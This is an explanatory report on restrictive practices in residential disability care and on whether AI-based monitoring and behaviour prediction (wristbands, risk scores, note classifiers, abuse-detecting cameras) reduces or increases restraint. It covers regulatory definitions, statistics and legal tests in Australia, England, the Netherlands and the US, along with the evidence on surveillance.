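# AI Behaviour Monitoring and Prediction in Residential Disability Care: Risks, Evidence and Safeguards

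## What are restrictive practices, and where does AI enter residential disability care?

Residential disability care is housing with paid staff for people with intellectual disability, autism or another lifelong disability who need help through the day and often through the night. Some homes are ordinary suburban houses shared by three or four people, and others are institutions with dozens of beds. Restrictive practices are actions that limit a person's rights or freedom of movement, such as holding a resident down, locking a door or giving a sedating drug. Staff sometimes use them, often because a resident has hit someone or hurt himself and they fear it will happen again. Some providers and regulators have begun to use sensors, cameras and software that analyses staff notes, hoping to notice distress or aggression earlier. Whether this leads staff to restrict residents less or more depends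 a good deal on how the homes already work.

### Living with staff

Residents may need staff to help them get out of bed, wash, eat, take medicine, spend money and leave the house. Mistakes in even routine support can be fatal. Valmar Support Services, an Australian provider, did not give the required support to residents with a known risk of choking, and one person choked to death. The Federal Court ordered $1.916 million in penalties, according to the *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) Commission. The Commission regulates services under the NDIS, a public scheme that pays for the support of about 740,000 Australians.

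Many residents cannot complain in words. Some have no speech and use gestures, pictures or sounds that only familiar people understand. Others can speak but cannot say when something happened or in what order. The listener is often the person the complaint is about, or a colleague who also cares for the resident. Even among NDIS participants as a whole, most of whom do not live in staffed homes, only a little over a third felt able to stand up for themselves in the second quarter of 2025–26, according to *Outcome area Safety, rights and justice*, a progress page from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW).

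So somebody else has to notice and write down what happens. When the Commission looked into group homes at seven of the country's largest providers, it reviewed about 7,000 incidents and complaints from a little over four years, including more than 1,700 serious injuries and a similar number of incidents of abuse. The true number may be higher, according to My Plan Manager's news item on the findings, *Group homes the focus of NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission inquiry*.

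People who have difficulty communicating also tend to face more restriction. Cairns's master's thesis, *Restrictive Practices in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025), cites research that found restrictive practices were 4.9 times more likely among people with communication disorders, and mechanical restraint was eight times as likely among people with hearing impairments. These are associations, and people with more severe disabilities may well have both more difficulty communicating and more restrictions. But Cairns also describes a plausible way that difficulty communicating could lead to restriction, because staff who do not understand a person mistake confusion for refusal.

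### The five regulated practices

Australian rules regulate five restrictive practices, which the NDIS Commission's *Regulated Restrictive Practices Guide* (2020) explains. The table lists the latest number of people subject to each, from the NDIS Commission's *Quarterly Performance Report Q4 2025-2026* (2026). The fourth column adds up the state figures, and a person subject to two practices is counted in two rows.

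| Practice | What it covers | Everyday example | People, April–June 2026 | People with an unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical restraint | Medication given mainly to influence behaviour, not to treat a diagnosed mental disorder or physical illness | A sedative before a bus trip so that a resident sits quietly | 10,354 | 2,757 |
| Environmental restraint | Limits on free access to places, objects or activities | A locked kitchen | 9,609 | 3,034 |
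| Physical restraint | Force against a person's body to stop or subdue movement, mainly to influence behaviour | Two workers hold a resident's arms until the hitting stops | 2,392 | 1,130 |
| Mechanical restraint | A device that prevents or restricts movement, mainly to influence behaviour | A bodysuit that the wearer cannot take off | 1,889 | 519 |
| Seclusion | Confinement alone in a room or space that the person cannot leave, or has been led to think they may not leave | Staff send a resident to the bedroom after an argument and hold the door shut | 616 | 234 |

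The Victorian Senior Practitioner, the official who oversees restrictive practices in the state, found that bodysuits were the most common mechanical restraint in Victoria in 2024–25.

Seclusion and environmental restraint are defined by their effect, so a locked kitchen counts whatever the reason for the lock. The other three practices are defined by their purpose. The same tablet is treatment if a doctor prescribed it for a diagnosed psychosis and restraint if its main purpose is to keep someone quiet, and nobody can tell which from the medicine chart. Pulling a resident back from a hot stove by reflex does not count as physical restraint. People disagree about borderline cases. *Report on Restrictive Practices* (Arthur, De Ruygt and colleagues, 2025) retells the complaint of a mother who thought it wrong to class her daughter's seatbelt, in use during a seizure, as a restriction. In a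 study that Cairns cites, 54% of healthcare practitioners did not regard bedrails as a restrictive practice, although the regulations there said they were.

Other countries use different definitions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 defines restraint as using or threatening force to make a person do something they resist, or restricting their liberty of movement whether or not they resist. If the restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty, the home needs a separate legal authorisation.

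The United States has no single list of restrictive practices, and states add their own definitions to the federal rules. Federal rules for Medicaid-funded institutions for people with intellectual disability forbid standing or as-needed programmes to control behaviour, whereas Australian behaviour support plans contained 5,346 as-needed chemical restraints in 2024–25. In Medicaid-funded community homes run by providers, staff may limit a resident's access to food or visitors only if the resident's plan documents a specific assessed need.

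The Dutch Care and Coercion Act, in force since 2020, defines involuntary care as care that the resident resists, or to which the resident or a representative has not agreed. If a resident cannot decide, the Act's safeguards also cover locking the person in, restricting their movement and giving behaviour-altering drugs outside professional guidelines, even if the representative agrees and nobody resists. The Act's list of measures that can count as involuntary care includes supervision of the resident, which is relevant to whether monitoring is itself restrictive.

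### What the totals count

From April to June 2026, the NDIS Commission counted 16,640 people subject to regulated restrictive practices, 2.1% of everyone in the scheme. The count covers anyone whose lodged behaviour support plan contains such a practice and anyone for whom a provider reported an unauthorised use. The Commission's *Behaviour Support and Restrictive Practices* (2024) defines a use as unauthorised if the state has not approved it or if it departs from the person's plan. The state figures for people with unauthorised use add up to 6,015, about 36% of the 16,640, though someone who moved between states may be counted twice.

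The annual number is larger than the quarterly one because the reports cover different people in different quarters. In 2024–25, providers reported unauthorised use of restrictive practices for 12,439 people. Of these, 4,243 had a single report, which the Commission treats as a one-off or an emergency, and the other two thirds had more than one.

The national figure of 2.1% is a poor guide to group homes, since most people in the scheme live elsewhere. Cairns surveyed the New Zealand disability sector and estimated that 49% to 77% of clients with intellectual or developmental disabilities were subject to at least one restrictive practice. A survey of that kind is weaker evidence than mandatory reporting, and its population is different, but the gap suggests that rates in some settings may be much higher than a national percentage.

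Older and more alarming numbers still circulate. For 2021–22 the Commission counted about 1.4 million unauthorised uses against 8,830 people and 5.58 million authorised uses against 8,685. The NDIS Review's *Reduction and elimination in the use of restrictive practices*, part of a government review of the scheme, called the unauthorised total "shocking and unacceptable". It may be, but a count of uses is hard to interpret. NDS, the association of Australian disability service providers, gives the standard example of a resident who receives a restraining medication three times a day for a week without an approved plan, which generates 21 reports. Over a year that would be 1,095 reports, while a single violent hold on the floor that breaks a resident's arm would generate one. There is also no obvious way to count uses when a kitchen stays locked all year.

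In 2021–22, there were about 160 unauthorised uses per person. Authorised uses came to about 640 per person, or nearly two a day, which looks much more like routine medication than a series of emergencies. From the last quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023, reported unauthorised uses rose from 410,657 to 439,322, while the number of people affected fell from 4,470 to 4,416, according to the NDIS Commission and its *Activity Report 1 January* (2023). Things would therefore seem to have got worse if measured by uses, but to have improved very slightly if measured by people affected.

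The number of restrictive practices written into plans doesn't show how often staff use them. An as-needed sedative is one entry in a plan whether staff give it twice a year or twice a day. The Commission set a target of reducing the number of practices "used" relative to the size of the scheme, and recorded it as met in 2024–25, but it measured the number written into plans. That number rose 5.9% to 47,911, across 16,563 people, in a year when the scheme grew 11.8%.

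Totals also depend on how restrictive practices are defined and how honestly providers report them. Cairns notes that documented restraint in Victoria fell sharply when the definition of chemical restraint changed to exclude regularly prescribed medication. NDS argues that high numbers reflect diligent reporting by registered providers. As a providers' association, it has an interest in saying so, but the argument is probably partly true, because a home that stops recording restrictive practices will appear to use fewer of them.

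Counts of people are steadier, and they suggest little change relative to the size of the scheme. *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission's Management of Restrictive Practices*, an audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), reports a quarterly average of 12,253 people with regulated restrictive practices in 2022–23. The ANAO's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission's Use of Regulatory Tools* reports 15,583 for 2024–25. The number rose by 27%, while the scheme grew by about a quarter between early 2023 and mid-2025.

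### What restraint does to people

Restraint can kill, because a person held face down, or with weight on the chest or back, may be unable to breathe, and the struggle for air can look like continued resistance. In 1998 the *Hartford Courant*, an American newspaper, documented 142 deaths during or shortly after restraint or seclusion over the preceding decade, in psychiatric as well as disability facilities. Cairns lists physical injury, trauma and death as risks for both the people restrained and the staff who restrain them. Current figures on restraint deaths in disability homes are hard to find. Australian providers notified the Commission of 816 deaths of participants in April to June 2026, but its published tables break these down by state, age and gender, not by cause.

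The psychological harm of restrictive practices has been described better than it has been measured. Arthur and colleagues quote people who were restrained in psychiatric wards, not disability homes. One recalled, "I thought they were going to kill me," and others spoke of nightmares long afterwards. There is almost no testimony of this kind from residents who speak few words. The Commission's guide warns that a restrictive practice can bring back memories of earlier abuse, cut a person off from ordinary activities and from staff, and replace one behaviour of concern with new ones. After long use, some people become anxious without the restraint or seek it out.

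Chemical restraint is the most widespread restrictive practice. The guide reports some evidence that drugs such as risperidone reduce behaviours of concern in the short term, but describes the overall evidence as limited and insufficient.

People disagree about how much restrictive practice is acceptable. The Commission accepts it as a last resort, if it is proportionate to the risk, takes the least restrictive form and lasts for the shortest possible time. NDS gives the example of a worker physically stopping someone from walking into traffic. *Restrictive Practices* (Spivakovsky, Steele and Wadiwel, 2023), a research report for Australia's royal commission on the abuse of disabled people, defines the practices as "legally authorised and/or socially and professionally sanctioned violence". Spivakovsky told The Hippocratic Post that the aim should be to stop them, not just reduce them.

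The traffic case is hard to argue with, but most of the restrictive practices counted are medication and locked doors. The disagreement is over whether "last resort" describes what happens in homes, and the evidence leans towards the critics. Cairns cites studies of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in which restraint was often the first and only method that staff tried, and the NDIS Review reports a perception that providers restrict people out of convenience or habit.

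### Behaviour as communication

Behaviour of concern means behaviour, such as aggression or self-injury, that staff judge to put someone at risk. Cairns's review gives estimates that 10% to 50% of people with intellectual or developmental disabilities show such behaviour, and this wide range shows how much the figure depends on who is judging. The Commission's guide attributes much of the behaviour to causes that the person cannot express in other ways, such as confusion, anxiety, trauma, sensory impairment, illness and pain.

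Colin, an invented resident, is 44, has an intellectual disability, and lives with three other men. He can say six or seven words clearly, but "hurt" is not one of them. When he has a toothache he hits out, usually at whichever worker is trying to brush his teeth. If two workers hold his arms, they prevent the blow, but his tooth still aches. If they sedate him, he may stop hitting while the infection spreads. Staff could fairly report that either measure had worked, because it stopped him from hitting anyone.

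Australian rules instead require positive behaviour support (PBS), which looks for the reasons behind a behaviour and changes the person's surroundings, skills and support. Its primary goal is quality of life, and its secondary goal is to reduce behaviour of concern. PBS starts with a functional behaviour assessment, which examines what triggers the behaviour and what the person gains or escapes by it. For Colin, the assessor would record when he hits, who is near and what happens next, and would soon see that hitting makes the toothbrush go away. That finding is correct but doesn't explain why he wants to avoid brushing. He might dislike it, or the brush might be pressing on an abscess, which is why the guide says a medical practitioner should exclude physical causes.

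An approved practitioner uses the results to write a behaviour support plan, in consultation with the person, family and carers. Colin's might include a visit to the dentist, a picture card for pain, a softer brush, and a worker he likes for the evening routine. If the plan also allows staff to hold his arms or give him a sedative, it must describe each practice and how staff will phase it out. Where the state has an authorisation process, the state must also approve the practice. There is less evidence that PBS reduces restraint than its official standing suggests, and many plans are poor. Even so, decisions by staff, and increasingly by software, are supposed to be based on the plan.

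### From sensor to staff response

Software can enter residential disability care at several connected points. A home may have only one of these tools, and some need no AI. For example, a door alarm that rings whenever the door opens does not learn from data.

The first stage is sensing. For example, a wristband records Colin's pulse and movement, and shows that he was awake and pacing at two in the morning. It detects physiological arousal but cannot distinguish toothache from excitement about a visit.

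Staff also keep a written record, typically in an electronic incident-reporting system. After the morning's trouble, a worker types that Colin became aggressive during hygiene, that staff redirected him and that he received his as-needed medication. The entry doesn't mention his tooth, and Colin has no part in writing it.

A text classifier, software trained on reports that people have already labelled, sorts reports into categories. It might file this one under "physical aggression" with medium severity, or send a report that hints at abuse to a manager. Classification is attractive because there are so many reports. Not counting unauthorised restrictive practices, Australian providers sent the Commission 9,753 notifications of deaths, injuries, abuse, neglect and similar incidents in April to June 2026, most of them due within 24 hours. The regulator also uses AI. According to ANU Cybernetics,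 at the Australian National University, the Commission uses Copilot, a generative AI assistant, to summarise documents and help with data analysis, and staff are responsible for reviewing the results.

A predictive risk model combines recent reports, sleep, time of day and perhaps the names on the roster into a score for how likely Colin is to hit someone in the next few hours. It learns to predict what staff wrote down as incidents, so blows that nobody recorded are missing from its training data.

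When the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen, a notification app sends the message "High risk, Colin, next two hours" to the phones of the workers on shift.

The last step is the staff response. The worker who reads the alert may have a digital version of the behaviour support plan open on the same phone. She might look in Colin's mouth and offer pain relief, or she might respond to the same alert by moving the other men out of the lounge, locking the kitchen and giving the sedative early. She then records what she did, and the system uses her note in its next prediction.

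### Four measures of accuracy

Claims about such systems rest on a few measures, and a made-up month for Colin shows how they relate. Suppose he is awake for 480 hours and hits out in 12 of them. The base rate, the share of waking hours in which the behaviour occurs, is 12 in 480, or 2.5%. The software scores every waking hour and sends an alert when the score is above its threshold.

Suppose the system catches 9 of the 12 bad hours. Its recall, the share of real episodes it catches, is 75%. Suppose it also raises a false alarm in one in ten of the 468 calm hours, or about 47 times. Staff then receive about 56 alerts in the month, of which 9 are right. Its precision, the share of alerts that a real episode follows, is about 16%.

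Precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the share of calm hours that trigger an alert. When *b* is small, false alarms far outnumber true ones. Lowering the alert threshold catches more episodes but usually reduces precision.

AUROC measures how well the software ranks hours by risk, regardless of the alert threshold. It is the chance that the software gave a higher score to a randomly chosen hour in which Colin hit out than to a randomly chosen calm hour. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Colin's imaginary software could have an AUROC of about 0.9, a score that a vendor would call excellent, even though five out of six of its alerts are false, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. For a housemate who hits out in one waking hour out of five, software with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have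 a precision of about 65%. A figure from a psychiatric ward or specialist clinic, where episodes may be frequent, therefore cannot be assumed to hold in a home where they are rare.

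## Does monitoring a resident count as a restrictive practice?

When an alert about Colin leads a worker to lock the kitchen, the lock is an environmental restraint. It is much less settled whether the wristband or camera behind the alert is also a restrictive practice. Regulators and rights organisations disagree, mostly because they use different tests. Some consider why a home uses the device, or whether it limits where the resident can go. Others consider whether he agreed to it, or whether it invades his privacy even if nobody acts on what it shows.

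### Australia: what staff do with the device

The NDIS Commission's *Surveillance technology*, a plain-language version of its guide for providers, covers devices that record what people do, track where they go or detect when they move. The Commission treats such a device as a restrictive practice when it stops someone from doing what they want. Its examples are alarms that staff use to keep a person from leaving a room, taking food from the fridge or going somewhere. An alarm that tells staff when someone at risk of falling gets out of bed is not a restrictive practice, because it lets staff help the person without stopping them from doing anything.

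Monitoring is not one of the five regulated restrictive practices, so it comes under the rules only when it serves one of them, usually environmental restraint.

The Government of Western Australia's *Surveillance and restrictive practice* (2026) also treats surveillance as not restrictive in itself, though staff often use it to enforce environmental restraint. But it defines surveillance more widely, to include a worker keeping someone in sight on an outing, so a home cannot avoid the question by replacing a camera with a person. The state suggests asking whether the surveillance is a response to behaviour, whether the person behaves differently because of it, whether it leaves them unable to reach items or places, and whether they find it restrictive.

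A device can therefore be restrictive even if staff never intervene. The state's example is a person who decides not to visit an adult shop because they know they are under surveillance. But officials offer the questions as an aid and do not say how many "yes" answers make a device restrictive, so two practitioners could reasonably disagree about the same tracker.

In Tasmania, an official called the Senior Practitioner authorises restrictive practices. According to the Office of the Senior Practitioner's booklet *Restrictive Practices in and around the home* (2025), surveillance technology is not restrictive in itself but is "likely" to be if staff use it to monitor or modify a person's behaviour. This distinction is hard to apply to cameras, since any camera pointed at a resident monitors behaviour. The booklet is clearer about worn trackers. A GPS device or smartwatch that staff use to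 follow someone's whereabouts is a restrictive practice and needs authorisation, but a smartwatch that the person wears to tell the time is not.

Until July 2025 Tasmania used a narrower test. According to the Office of the Senior Practitioner's fact sheet *Restrictive practices*, the old law covered only actions whose primary purpose was to control behaviour, and it exempted anything therapeutic. The office's *Surveillance and Monitoring of People with a Disability* (2021), written under that law, advised that monitoring might count as a restrictive practice if staff used a device to stop someone from leaving. Providers can easily avoid a purpose test because almost any device can be described as a safety measure.

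### Privacy, even when nobody intervenes

By contrast, *Surveillance*, from the charity the British Institute of Human Rights, calls surveillance a restrictive practice because it limits the right to respect for private and family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. On this view, surveillance is restrictive even if staff never act on the footage.

On this view, a public body that wants to monitor someone has to show that a law allows it, that the monitoring has a legitimate aim, and that no less restrictive option would do. The British Institute of Human Rights thinks it would be very difficult to justify cameras only to train staff, reduce staffing or reassure relatives. It adds that a court may need to authorise the loss of someone's private life because this is such a large restriction.

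The Institute quotes two people with very different experiences of monitoring. Angela has a camera in her bedroom, as does everyone else where she lives, and cannot dress or use the toilet unwatched. "I hate it!" she says. Ben's staff use a GPS tracker, so he can go out without people beside him all the time. The Institute's definition counts both the camera and the tracker as restrictive practices, although the Institute also thinks Ben's tracker increases his freedom. Calling the tracker a restriction accurately describes its effect on his privacy but is rather misleading about its effect on his life. The Institute's position is still coherent, because it requires somebody to justify restrictions rather than banning them.

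### Agreement and objection

Under the Dutch Care and Coercion Act, the same camera can be involuntary care for a resident who resists it and ordinary care for one who accepts it. The Act's extra protection for residents who cannot decide for themselves does not cover supervision alone. A monitor can therefore fall outside the Act's safeguards if a relative agrees and the resident does not resist, and a resident may not resist a sensor under the mattress because they don't know it is there.

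Until June 2026, English law followed a 2014 ruling known as *Cheshire West*. People who lacked the mental capacity to consent to their care were deprived of their liberty, the most serious category of restriction, if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. A camera alone never met that test, but sensors that told staff where someone was at every hour could contribute to continuous supervision.

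The UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West* on 2 June 2026. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), decision-makers must now weigh the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions, and no factor is decisive. The purpose of the restrictions matters again, a year after Tasmania dropped its general purpose test, and so does the person's attitude. Someone without legal capacity can still give valid consent if they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can show whether they are happy with them. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

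This probably gives monitoring less weight. The judges described locking a care home's doors, to stop residents from wandering into the street, as a fairly limited restriction (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, 2026). If so, a sensor on the same door can hardly be a greater restriction. However, the judges also listed electronic monitoring, along with sedatives and restraint devices, among measures open to overuse, misuse and abuse (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, 2026).

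The Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes one of the first rulings under the new test for deprivation of liberty. It concerned a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism who lived in a supported placement with extensive restrictions. His arrangements included CCTV monitoring, according to a case summary, *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)*. The judge found no deprivation of liberty, but added that the man could not have given valid consent to one. The local authority agreed to fund an advocate for 12 months, and the judge saw no need to order a court review to protect the man's privacy rights. Under the old test he would very likely have had regular independent reviews. Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, which had intervened in the Supreme Court case, called the Supreme Court's judgment "the biggest rollback of disability rights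 in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026).

Objection now receives more emphasis, but behaviour monitoring could make it harder to recognise. The government guidance *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) advises staff that a person may be objecting when they try to leave or push staff away during care. An incident-reporting system would probably record the same acts as absconding and aggression. When Colin hits the worker holding the toothbrush, that may be the only way he can show that he objects. Software that helps staff prevent the blow could also remove this evidence, particularly if they prevent it with a sedative.

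### Six hard cases

The table applies four of these positions to six devices. Some entries are the organisations' own views of the device or a close equivalent, and others are inferences from their tests. All the entries for the wristband and the notes software are inferences.

| Device | NDIS Commission | Government of Western Australia | Office of the Senior Practitioner (Tasmania) | British Institute of Human Rights |
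|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed alarm for someone at risk of falling | No | Probably not | No | Probably, but easy to justify |
| Door sensor that brings staff to turn a resident back | Yes | Yes, as part of environmental restraint | Yes | Yes |
| GPS tag that lets someone go out alone | No | Probably not, unless the person finds it restrictive | Yes | Yes, though it adds to freedom |
| Bedroom camera that only software watches | Providers should not use one | Depends on the four questions | Likely, if it monitors behaviour | Yes, and hard to justify |
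| Wristband that infers stress | Only once staff use it to stop something | Depends partly on the person's reaction | Unclear | Probably |
| Software that reads daily notes | No | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |

The bed alarm and the door sensor may be the same piece of hardware. If the worker who hears the door alert goes for a walk with Colin, her response is not restrictive under the Australian tests. If she is alone at two in the morning with three other men asleep, she will probably turn him back. The same sensor, with the same settings, can therefore be a support during the day and a restraint at night. Under Tasmania's booklet, keeping someone in because there is too little support is also likely to be restrictive.

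Whether the GPS tag is restrictive also depends on how staff use it. Western Australia's document includes an example of a provider that tracks a person so that staff can tell him to stop when he walks towards a particular house, because of worries about drugs. Staff could use Ben's tracker the same way. Tasmania requires authorisation for both uses. This seems heavy-handed for Ben, who would otherwise need a worker at his side, but it means someone outside the home checks what the tracker is for.

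The NDIS Commission advises against cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms and makes no exception for those watched only by software, though vendors can argue that these leave privacy intact because no person sees the images. Someone will also want to check the alerts. If staff open a clip each time and five out of six alerts are false, as in Colin's hypothetical month, most clips will show a man alone in his bedroom with nothing wrong. Angela would have no way of knowing whether a person was looking.

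Criminal law may also apply. In Queensland it can be an offence to film someone without consent in a private place or during a private act, according to the Office of the Public Advocate's *Inquiry into the use of electronic monitoring at disability accommodation sites* (2014). The offence requires that the recording be made to observe or record the private act, and it is unclear how that would apply when a program does the observing.

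### What continuous inference adds

An ordinary camera can also run all day, but hardly anyone watches the footage beyond a worker glancing at the screen or someone looking back through a recording after an injury, so residents keep a good deal of privacy by accident. Software that scores Colin once a minute through his 480 waking hours in a month produces 28,800 scores. Western Australia advises homes to limit surveillance to particular events or times of day. Building a predictive model creates pressure to monitor more widely, because developers need data from calm hours as well as bad ones to teach the model the difference.

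The output is also a different kind of information from footage. Footage shows that Colin was pacing, and a worker who knows him may think of his tooth. A label such as "agitated" is already a conclusion about how he feels. He can't keep that private the way he can close the bathroom door on a worker, because the wristband still reads his pulse. Suppose it registers stress whenever his brother visits. Staff might decide that the visits upset him and cut them short, when he is delighted. Limiting his visitors would probably be a restrictive practice in Tasmania, but the mistaken inference that led to it would not be.

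A worker who found Colin difficult in March may have left by June, but the worker's scores can stay on file and be used to justify locking a door two years later. Software that reads daily notes can also use entries written years before the home bought it. Colin has no device to notice, refuse or take off. The Commission suggests that providers consider technology that participants can turn off when they want privacy, but this advice makes much more sense for a camera than for a file of notes.

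Definitions written for devices cover AI monitoring poorly. The Commission's three kinds of surveillance technology record what someone does, track where they go or detect when they move. A wristband that infers stress from pulse does not obviously do any of these. The Queensland inquiry defined electronic monitoring as capturing audio, visual, positional or virtual information about a person, but software that analyses old notes captures nothing new. Western Australia's definition, which involves tracking behaviour or movement, might be wide enough.

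Tests based on the resident's reaction have a different weakness. Someone who doesn't know that a system is scoring him will not change his behaviour, complain, resist or object. So Western Australia's questions about the person's reaction, the Dutch test of resistance and the English attention to objection are weakest for the residents with the least understanding of the technology.

Tasmania could close some of the gap without a new law. Its *Disability Rights, Inclusion and Safeguarding Act 2024* defines a restrictive practice as one that restricts a person's rights or freedom of movement and is either on the national list of five or added by the Senior Practitioner. Continuous inference about a resident could meet the first part of that definition, because privacy is a right and the Senior Practitioner's office warns that surveillance technology can seriously infringe it. The practice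 is not on the list, but the Senior Practitioner could add it.

There are reasonable objections to counting monitoring as a restrictive practice. A manager who reads Colin's notes and works out that Thursdays are hard for him is doing what positive behaviour support requires, and it would be strange to make her get permission because a computer helped. Authorisation also takes time, and a rule that covered every bed alarm would leave officials less time to review the use of seclusion and sedatives. These objections are strong against regulating all monitoring, but weaker against regulating a system that scores a named resident all day and sends the scores to the people who can restrain him.

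### What the classification changes

If a device counts as part of a restrictive practice in Tasmania, the Office of the Senior Practitioner's *Restrictive Practice Guideline* (2025) requires the provider to apply to the Senior Practitioner with a behaviour support plan and appoint an employee to oversee the practice. The resident must have an Independent Person, a volunteer who explains the practice and the right to have the decision reviewed. For NDIS participants, the provider must also report use of the practice to the Commission every month. Unauthorised use may amount to assault, and the provider must notify the Senior Practitioner of it within five business days.

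If a monitoring device does not count as a restrictive practice, the provider does not have to seek the state's approval, and the monitoring never appears in the national figures on restrictive practices. Privacy law still applies, and the NDIS Commission still expects providers to tell residents what technology they use and who will see the information, ask residents what they think of it, and check regularly that residents still need it. The provider makes the first judgement about whether the device counts, and has an obvious reason to classify it as a support instead.

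Queensland's inquiry gives some idea of how homes monitor residents when left to decide for themselves. In 2013 official visitors went to 861 disability accommodation sites and found electronic monitoring of residents at 13% of them, split about evenly between audio and visual devices. Only 31% of the sites that monitored residents had a policy on it. Health was the most common reason for monitoring, at 45%, and challenging behaviour accounted for 10%, yet residents under restrictive practices were more likely than others to be monitored. The figures are old and leave out GPS, wristbands and software, but they suggest that monitoring tends to be more common among people whom staff already restrict.

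In England, a finding that someone is deprived of liberty brings formal authorisation, a representative or advocate, and a route to court. Without that finding, the home must still justify monitoring under Article 8 and follow the Mental Capacity Act, but there may be no scheduled outside review, as in AR's case.

Colin lives in Tasmania. If a worker hears the door sensor and sends him back to bed without authorisation, the provider has to report it. If she sees a high score in the software and sits outside his bedroom until morning, and he stays in because she is there, it is quite possible that nobody will report it.

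## Does surveillance reduce abuse, injury or restraint?

Homes give three main reasons for watching residents. A camera might catch a worker who abuses someone, a sensor might prevent a fall or other accident, and a tracker might let staff unlock a door or stop using physical restraint. These purposes need different arrangements, though people tend to call them all safety. To catch abuse, a camera has to film the staff, and someone not on the shift has to look at the footage. A fall sensor needs a worker free to come when it goes off. A tracker replaces a lock only if staff then open the door. Evidence that bed alarms bring help faster therefore does not show that a camera in the lounge deters assault.

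Few studies have examined whether surveillance reduces abuse, injury or restraint in disability homes. Most available figures come from psychiatric wards, and most research on trackers comes from dementia care.

### Catching abuse by staff

In 2024 a worker at the Anderson Center for Autism in Dutchess County, New York, grabbed a 19-year-old autistic resident by the genitals and pushed him down a hallway. A whistleblower contacted the resident's parents, who then received a video of the assault. The worker admitted both this assault and hitting another resident on the head with an object, and a court sentenced him to one to three years in prison, according to CBS News' *New York parents sue autism center*. The centre said it did not know about the assault until the arrest because the whistleblower, a former trainee, had a duty to report it and never did.

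In response, the resident's father, Anil Babbar, built Guardian Watch AI, software that analyses live video from any camera. When it classes movement as violent or abnormal, it generates a report and notifies mandated reporters, people with a legal duty to report suspected abuse. They decide whether the clip shows abuse or something else, such as a resident in sensory overload. According to FOX 5 NY's *AI tool aims to catch abuse in group homes after shocking video*, the software is about 70% accurate at detecting violent incidents, and Babbar hopes to reach 90% to 95% with more training data. Two professors at the University of Iowa (2025) are developing similar cameras to detect child abuse.

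"Accuracy" could mean several things here, and the base rate matters as much as it did for Colin. Suppose one in 1,000 of the clips analysed shows an assault, and the software correctly classifies 70% of violent clips and 70% of harmless ones. About one alert in 430 would then be a real assault. If it correctly classified 95% of each, about one alert in 54 would be real. An actual system might do better, since an empty corridor is easy to classify. But a reviewer who opens dozens of harmless clips for every assault will probably become careless.

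Software that looks for violent movement will also miss a good deal of abuse, such as withholding dinner, insulting a resident or quietly holding a bedroom door shut. It may flag two workers carrying out an approved hold, or a resident who flaps his arms when he is excited. A tool that a father built to watch staff could therefore produce many alerts about residents.

Who receives the alerts also matters. The trainee at Anderson had a duty to report and, by the centre's account, kept quiet. If the alerts go to mandated reporters who work in the same home, the system depends on people in the trainee's position. Also sending alerts to a relative or regulator would address this problem better than raising the system's accuracy from 70% to 90%.

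Whether ordinary cameras deter abuse is largely unknown because hardly anyone has tested them. *Watching Over or Watching Out* (Lowry and Dunbar, 2025) reports that the Council on Quality and Leadership, an American body that accredits disability services, found minimal peer-reviewed research to support the idea. The paper also quotes the NDIS Commission's 2022 practice guide, which cites a 2017 literature review by Brent Hayward that found no evidence that homes can rely on such technology to keep disabled residents safe from abuse or neglect. The guide adds that cameras may be a sign of abuse when staff use them for their own convenience.

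The National Council on Severe Autism's *NCSA Supports Kentucky Legislation to Enhance Group Home Safety* (2025) makes an argument that many families make. The Council, an American advocacy group, wanted Kentucky to give guardians the option of cameras in group homes. It describes a woman, Caroline, who has had 117 unexplained injuries. Some residents can neither report abuse nor testify about it, so a recording may be the only account from their side. The Council also cites a study in which cases with disabled victims more often led to prosecution when there was video evidence. It argues that people who need help with washing and toileting have never had much privacy, and that opposing cameras mainly protects abusers.

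Scope Australia, a provider, argues in *Does surveillance technology harm or hinder safeguarding in SIL accommodation and services?* that cameras only record incidents, and that footage helps only if someone watches it continuously, when workers should be with residents. It says training, supervision and a good workplace culture do far more to prevent abuse, and advises families who think there is too little support to ask for more funded staff. Scope has an interest in the question because cameras would film its own workers.

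Families can fairly answer that they want the recording itself. The Anderson video did not prevent anything, but the worker went to prison. Scope's point about continuous watching is also weaker for software, which can analyse every feed all day, although staff then have to deal with the false alarms. The Council on Severe Autism can also point out that abuse went undetected for years in homes that already had training and regulation.

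The Council's privacy argument is weaker. A worker who helps someone wash leaves afterwards and keeps no recording. Group homes are shared, so a camera that one guardian wants in the lounge would film everyone who uses the room. Lowry and Dunbar point out that, under the Medicaid rule on assessed needs, one resident's need cannot justify filming the others.

Disabled people disagree about surveillance. Emma Dalmayne, who works with an autistic-led organisation in London, started the petition *Protect Vulnerable Autistic Children*, which calls for CCTV in special schools, after a camera recorded a teaching assistant attacking an autistic child for 20 minutes. The footage was presumably valuable afterwards, but the camera did not stop the attack, so supporters and opponents of CCTV could both cite the case.

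### Preventing assaults, self-harm and falls

The largest body of evidence comes from psychiatric wards. In *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of CCTV, bedroom monitoring, body-worn cameras, GPS and wearable sensors. They rated half the studies as low quality, and nine studies had declared conflicts of interest, such as funding from the manufacturer. They found insufficient evidence that the technologies improve safety or reduce costs.

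Griffiths and colleagues rated thirteen of the fifteen studies that measured effects as low quality. The only one they rated as high quality looked at alcohol and drug use on wards, not violence or restraint. Most of the better research in the review is about what patients and staff think of cameras.

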